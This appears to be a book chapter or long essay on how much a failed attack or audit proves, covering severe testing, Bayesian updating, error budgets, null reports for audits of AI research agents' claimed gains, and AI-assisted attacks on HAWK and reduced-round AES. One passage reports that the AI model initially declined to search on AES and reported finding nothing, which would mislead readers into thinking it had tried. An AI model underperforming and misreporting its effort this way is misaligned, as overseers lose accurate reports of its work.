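Karl Popper argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934, in English 1959) that no number of passed tests can prove a theory, because it may fail the next one. He called a theory that has survived testing *corroborated*, and held that the degree of corroboration depends more on the severity of the tests than on their number. In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963) he treated a test as severe if the theory predicts a result that would be unlikely given everything else people know. Timing a kernel again on the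 machine and inputs where it was fast yesterday is a mild test by this standard, since everybody expects it to be fast today.

Popper treated corroboration as a report on how a theory had fared so far, not as a probability or a forecast. He also insisted that the tests be sincere attempts at refutation, but admitted that he could not reduce sincerity to a formula. Planting flaws for the red team to find partly makes up for the lack of a formula, because a team that isn't really trying will miss those too.

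The philosopher Deborah Mayo made severity a property of the test procedure, one that people can often calculate. In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), a claim passes a severe test if the data agree with it and the procedure would very probably have given a less favourable result had the claim been false. If the procedure had almost no chance of exposing a flaw, Mayo calls the result "bad evidence, no test". Unlike Popper, she thinks passing a severe test is a positive reason to rely on the claim.

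How severe an audit is depends on the claim being tested. If an auditor who is good at catching weak baselines but poor at catching data leaks finds no problems, that is good evidence that the baseline was fair but hardly any evidence that the data were clean. The statement that a gain "survived an audit" doesn't show which of these claims was well tested.

### Updating a belief

A Bayesian starts with a probability that the gain is real and revises it in the light of the result. Let d be the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, which is the chance that the audit wrongly refutes a real gain. A real gain survives with probability 1 − f and a false one with probability 1 − d, so

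odds after a failed attack = odds before × (1 − f) ÷ (1 − d)

where the odds are the probability that the gain is real divided by the probability that it is false. With even odds, a 5% false-alarm rate and a 60% detection rate, the multiplier is 0.95 ÷ 0.40, or about 2.4, and belief in the gain rises from 50% to about 70%. The table gives the result for other starting beliefs and detection rates, with the same false-alarm rate.

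| Belief before the attack | After, if d = 20% | After, if d = 60% | After, if d = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 21% | 68% |
| 50% | 54% | 70% | 95% |
| 90% | 91% | 96% | 99% |

A pass from an auditor can be weak evidence that a project is clean. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah tested an AI auditor that, when it read only the paper, flagged clean projects almost as often as flawed ones. A pass would therefore raise a 50% belief that a project is clean to only 51%. When the auditor was given the logs and code, a pass would raise that belief to 76%.

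Several failed attacks are stronger evidence than one, but only if they could have found different flaws. Three independent failures by teams with a 60% detection rate would raise belief that a gain is real from 50% to 93%. But if 30% of false gains rest on a kind of flaw that none of the three teams can see, and each team catches six in seven of the others, three failures would raise belief only to 74%, even though each team's detection rate is still 60%. Adding more teams of the same kind would never push it much higher.

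Mayo and the Bayesians disagree about the starting belief. Consider a research agent whose reported gains are real only 1% of the time. If one of them survives an audit with a 95% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, the formula gives a 16% chance that it is real. Mayo would say that this gain has passed a severe test, and that the agent's record on other claims is not evidence about this one. Bayesians reply that anyone who acted on such passes would be wrong five times out of six.

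For a funder who has to decide on a thousand reports, the Bayesian answer is the useful one, provided that somebody has measured the agent's record. Often nobody has, so the starting belief is a guess that can outweigh the audit's result. The auditor can avoid a dispute over that guess by publishing the detection and false-alarm rates and letting readers supply their own starting beliefs.

They also disagree about whether results that did not occur should affect how the evidence is read. On a strict Bayesian view, only the data obtained matter, whatever rule the team used to decide when to stop collecting them. Mayo objects that a team free to continue until it gets the answer it wants has run a much weaker test. The two views differ less when somebody chooses which audits to publish, because a careful Bayesian will treat that choice as part of the evidence.

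### No successes in 96 attempts

Some audits repeat one kind of attempt many times. In the yacht and radar audits, 96 fresh agents tried to match the original agent's result without its measurements, and all of them failed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that remains plausible is the one that makes this chance equal to a small number α chosen in advance:

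(1 − p)^n = α, so p_upper = 1 − α^(1/n)

Ning and colleagues chose α = 0.01. The 96th root of 0.01 is 0.9532, which gives an upper bound of 0.0468 on the true success rate. If the rate were higher, 96 straight failures would happen less than 1% of the time. They had decided beforehand to require a bound of 0.05 or lower, which takes at least 90 attempts.

If n random inputs produce no failure, the *rule of three* puts the upper bound on the failure rate at about 3 ÷ n, at 95% confidence. For example, if 300 random inputs produce no failure, the failure rate is probably below 1%. The rule works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when the failure rate p is small. At 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6 ÷ n.

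A low bound on the success rate does not show that no route exists. If a way of matching the result worked 1% of the time, 96 attempts would all miss it with probability 0.99^96, or 38.1%. A 99% chance of finding it would take 459 attempts. If the true rate were at the bound of 4.68%, an opponent who made 50 more attempts would have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once.

Both formulas assume that future attempts will resemble past ones. Every agent in the two audits ran the same DeepSeek model with the same materials and budget, so the bound applies only to that model under those conditions. If the solution needs an idea that the model never produces, running more sessions won't help. A stronger model might produce the idea immediately, and the 96 failures don't measure how likely that is.

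The rule of three has the same limit when the attempts are test inputs. It bounds how often a random user will meet a failure. The attacks on hash functions showed that an opponent who has read the program doesn't choose inputs at random. Such an opponent may start with the one input in a billion that breaks it.

### HAWK

Cryptographers have long published claims for others to attack. The designers of a scheme say how many operations it would take to break it, but they can usually prove only that an attacker would have to solve some mathematical problem. The belief that the problem is hard rests largely on failed attempts to solve it.

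HAWK is a digital signature scheme, in which the owner of a private key signs a message and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. HAWK's designers meant it to resist quantum computers and entered it in a competition run by NIST, the US standards agency. Both keys describe the same *lattice*, a regular grid of points, which has 1,024 or 2,048 dimensions in the two versions proposed for use. The public description is scrambled, and an attacker who can recover a tidy one can forge signatures.

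Experts did attack HAWK. In 2024 one group found a symmetry of the lattice that broke an assumption in its security argument, and the designers amended the assumption. In 2025, Chevignard and Mureau tried in *Ideally HAWKward* to adapt a method that had worked on related lattices, but found that it would need to search far too large a set. The same year, van Gent and Pulles proved in *HAWK: Having Automorphisms Weakens Key* that an attacker who knew one more symmetry could halve the scheme's security in bits. They took this as evidence that such a symmetry is hard to find, but added that the underlying problem might equally well be easier than people assumed.

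In May 2026 NIST (2026) advanced HAWK to the third round with eight other candidates. A post in the forum thread *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026) quotes NIST's warning that HAWK and another candidate, SQIsign, rely on "relatively novel security assumptions".

The extra symmetry had been found by the following month, when Anthropic shared its attack with HAWK's designers. The company published the attack on 28 July. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher who did not specialize in lattices, found and checked an attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. By then, HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Straznickas and Weis, in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, put the number of operations needed to recover a key at no more than 2^108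 for the smaller of the two proposed versions, down from 2^150. For the larger version, the number fell from 2^288 to 2^182.

Both numbers are still far beyond what any computer can do, so the attack showed that HAWK was weaker than claimed, but nobody can use it to forge signatures in the proposed versions. The designers had also offered a third, deliberately small version as a target. The released code recovers a key for that version in about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server, according to The Hacker News (2026). The HAWK team confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme on 29 July, the day after the announcement. Doubling the size of the keys would have restored the security but made HAWK uncompetitive.

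The earlier failures had much in common. HAWK's arithmetic uses numbers built from a complex number ζ, and that number system has exactly three symmetries that undo themselves when applied twice. Straznickas and Weis write that all the earlier work they know of along these lines used the same one, which swaps ζ with 1/ζ. Their own attack uses the one that changes ζ to −ζ, and they say the third would have worked equally well. In Mayo's terms, the two years of review tested attacks through the first symmetry reasonably severely but barely tested attacks through the other two. That is easy to say afterwards, since someone still had to work out how to use a different symmetry.

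Even the successful search for an attack nearly failed. Mythos ran as several agents, and the first to look at the key idea rejected it as infeasible. A second agent kept pursuing the idea and eventually convinced the first.

### SIKE and AES

SIKE, a method for two parties to agree on a secret key, was broken much more severely. It had just reached the fourth round of an earlier NIST competition when Castryck and Decru (2022) published an attack on SIDH, the protocol it is based on, in *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH*. Sutherland (2022), in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, reports that their code broke SIKE's lowest security level in less than an hour on a single processor core and its highest in about 20 hours. Larger keys would not have made SIKE secure, because the attack's running time grows only modestly with key size.

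Each user of SIKE publishes the images of certain points on a curve, and cryptographers had long suspected that these might help an attacker. *How to not break SIDH* (Martindale and Panny, 2019) listed natural-looking attacks, three of which tried to use those points, and explained why each seemed to fail. The paper was right about every method it listed, but Castryck and Decru's attack combined the same points with a theorem about products of elliptic curves that nobody had thought to apply.

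The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) has held up much better. NIST adopted it in 2001, and few ciphers have had more scrutiny. AES scrambles data in repeated rounds, ten in its most common form, and researchers attack versions with fewer rounds to see how much safety margin is left. In July 2026 Anthropic also announced that Mythos had sped up the best attack of its kind on seven-round AES by a factor of 200 to 800. The attack still needs about 2^105 messages encrypted under the same key, which no one could ever collect, and it does not work on the full cipher.

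A failed attack gives better grounds for confidence when the attackers report how far they got than when they say nothing, because readers can see whether the defence is weakening. Here, a new kind of attacker got only slightly further. Auditors of a claimed gain can do the same. If the claim is a speedup of 1.3, they can report that a claim of 1.6 would have failed and one of 1.4 would have survived, so readers can see the margin. However, Anthropic's result is not a failed attack on all ten rounds, because the researcher had directed the model at seven.

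An early null result from the same project was uninformative because the model had refused to search. In its first runs on AES, Mythos wrote that it had found nothing because there was nothing easy to find, and it proposed changing the target. Anyone who read only that report would have thought it had searched and failed. The researcher replied that models tend to think the problem is impossible and so don't try. After a few more blunt messages and about three days of work, the model found the main idea of the new attack.

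Long survival also doesn't prove that anyone looked hard for a flaw. For a lightweight cipher called LEA, the best published attack on 13 of its 24 rounds needs 2^98 pairs of messages. Anthropic says that Mythos reduced this to below 2^30, with an attack that runs in under an hour on a desktop computer, but the company has not yet published the details.

None of this shows how often a claim that survives an attack later fails. The cryptographer Jonathan Katz, quoted in The Quantum Insider's *Post-Quantum Safe Algorithm Candidate Cracked in an Hour on a PC*, noted that SIKE was the second scheme in six months, after Rainbow, to be completely broken after reaching NIST's third round. But broken schemes get more news coverage than intact ones, so we can't estimate a failure rate from a few famous cases.

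### When a failed attack goes out of date

Whether the evidence from a failed attack goes out of date depends on the claim. If a kernel is said to be 1.3 times as fast on a fixed range of inputs and one kind of GPU, better auditors don't make that less likely to be true, and the evidence from the old audit is as good as it ever was. But a claim that nobody can cheat a scoring system depends on who is trying now. Last year's failed attack is evidence that the scorer withstood last year's research agent, and it may not withstand this year's.

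Better auditors make the first kind of claim worth testing again. Say the original audit caught 60% of false gains, and gains that passed it were 70% likely to be real. If a new auditor catches 95% of false gains, including all those the old one would have caught, about a quarter of the gains that passed the old audit would fail the new one. The rest would be 95% likely to be real. A funder who skips the second audit is relying on many gains that a cheap test would expose as false.

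Auditing at fixed intervals would work poorly because attackers can improve suddenly. Van Gent and Pulles published their warning in June 2025, and it led to no attack for about a year, until a new kind of attacker produced one in less than a week. Auditors can detect such jumps by testing each new model on the same secret set of planted flaws, and can repeat old audits when the detection rate rises sharply. In cryptography, the public benchmark CryptanalysisBench might serve a similar purpose. The Hacker News reports that five models broke between 65% and 86% of its easier schemes, and between six and 12 of the full-strength ones.

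It is also better to test before people depend on the result. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thinks AI became good at breaking codes at almost the best possible time, because the world is only now choosing its new algorithms. HAWK's designers lost a great deal of work when it was withdrawn, but no one had to replace it in a running system.

Checking attacks may become slower than finding them. The attack on HAWK was easy to confirm because it produces a working key. Nobody can run the AES attack in full. The model found the method in a week, but two researchers who were not cryptographers took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

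### Attacks that nobody hears about

A claimant who can choose which audits to publish can make a false gain look well tested. With a 60% detection rate, a false gain passes any one audit 40% of the time. If the claimant commissions three independent audits and publishes only one that the gain passed, a false gain will have a pass to publish 78% of the time. Readers who know this should raise their belief that the gain is real from 50% to only 56%, compared with 70% for a single audit announced in advance. With five audits to choose from, a published pass should raise that belief by only two percentage points.

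Ning and colleagues close this loophole with an error budget. Every confirmatory audit that starts uses up part of a total fixed in advance, even if fresh agents match the result or the audit never finishes. If the total is 5% and the claimant plans five audits, each gets an α of 1%, and discarding an unwelcome audit does not restore its share. The rule needs outside records of every start, because otherwise the claimant could deny that an audit took place.

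Attackers leave failures unpublished too, usually because nobody wants to read about them. So "No one has broken it in two years" could mean that two hundred people tried or that two did. Martindale and Panny presented their failures at CFAIL, a conference for research that didn't work out, and said they hoped to save newcomers some time. Such papers can also help an attacker. The last step of the attack on HAWK follows a procedure that van Gent and Pulles had already published, which anyone who could supply the missing symmetry could use.

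An unclaimed bounty is ambiguous in the same way. If a flaw exists and 20 people each have a 5% chance of finding it, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them will, so getting no reports raises belief in the gain from 50% to 74%. If only two people looked, it raises belief to 53%. The owner sees no reports in either case, but counting downloads of the test code, or the hours of free computer time that hunters used, would help distinguish the two cases.

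Offering a smaller prize for an easier target also shows whether anyone is looking. In June 2021 Microsoft offered $5,000 and $50,000 for breaking two reduced versions of SIKE. Two researchers won the smaller prize within 12 weeks, so capable people were interested. The larger prize went unclaimed until Castryck and Decru won it in July 2022. Sutherland says that their program solves that version in under five minutes. For those 13 months, the unclaimed $50,000 was fair evidence that known methods could not easily break the larger version, but it was not evidence about whether a new method like Castryck and Decru's could.

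### What to put in a null report

A *null report* is what auditors publish when their attack fails. It should let a reader work out how likely the attack would have been to succeed if the gain were false. The entries below are for an imaginary audit of a GPU kernel.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim attacked | The saved kernel runs at least 1.3 times as fast as compiled PyTorch on every input from a published generator |
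| Attackers | Two GPU engineers and one AI agent, all chosen and paid for by the funder |
| Hours | 120 hours of the engineers' time and 400 GPU-hours |
| Access | The code, the input generator and the research agent's logs, but not its discarded kernels |
| Methods | Altered values, stronger baselines and a reading of the code; nobody tried a second model of GPU |
| Detection rate | 17 of 25 planted flaws, made up of 12 of 13 timing faults and 5 of 12 memory faults |
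| Bound | No speedup below 1.3 on 300 random inputs, so at 95% confidence at most 1% of the generator's inputs fall short |
| Review date | 1 June 2027, or earlier if a new model finds at least 22 of the 25 planted flaws |

The methods row deserves the most care and should include the ideas the team dropped and why. A list of the symmetries people had tried on HAWK would have had one entry out of a possible three. Auditors may worry that listing what they didn't try shows a dishonest claimant or an attacker where the gaps are. That risk is small for a speed claim. Where it is serious, auditors can give the funder the full list and publish a summary, stating that it is incomplete.

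Readers can learn little from the number of hours without knowing the methods, as the first AES runs showed, or from the bound without knowing the detection rate. In the example, 300 good results on random inputs would not reveal a fault in the timing code that inflated all 300.

A reader who beforehand gave this kernel's gain an even chance of being real, and who assumes a 5% false-alarm rate, should now put that probability at about 75%. Because the funder planted only 25 flaws, anything from 65% to 85% would be reasonable. If the reader thinks a false speedup would most likely come from a memory fault like Sakana's, the probability is closer to 62%.
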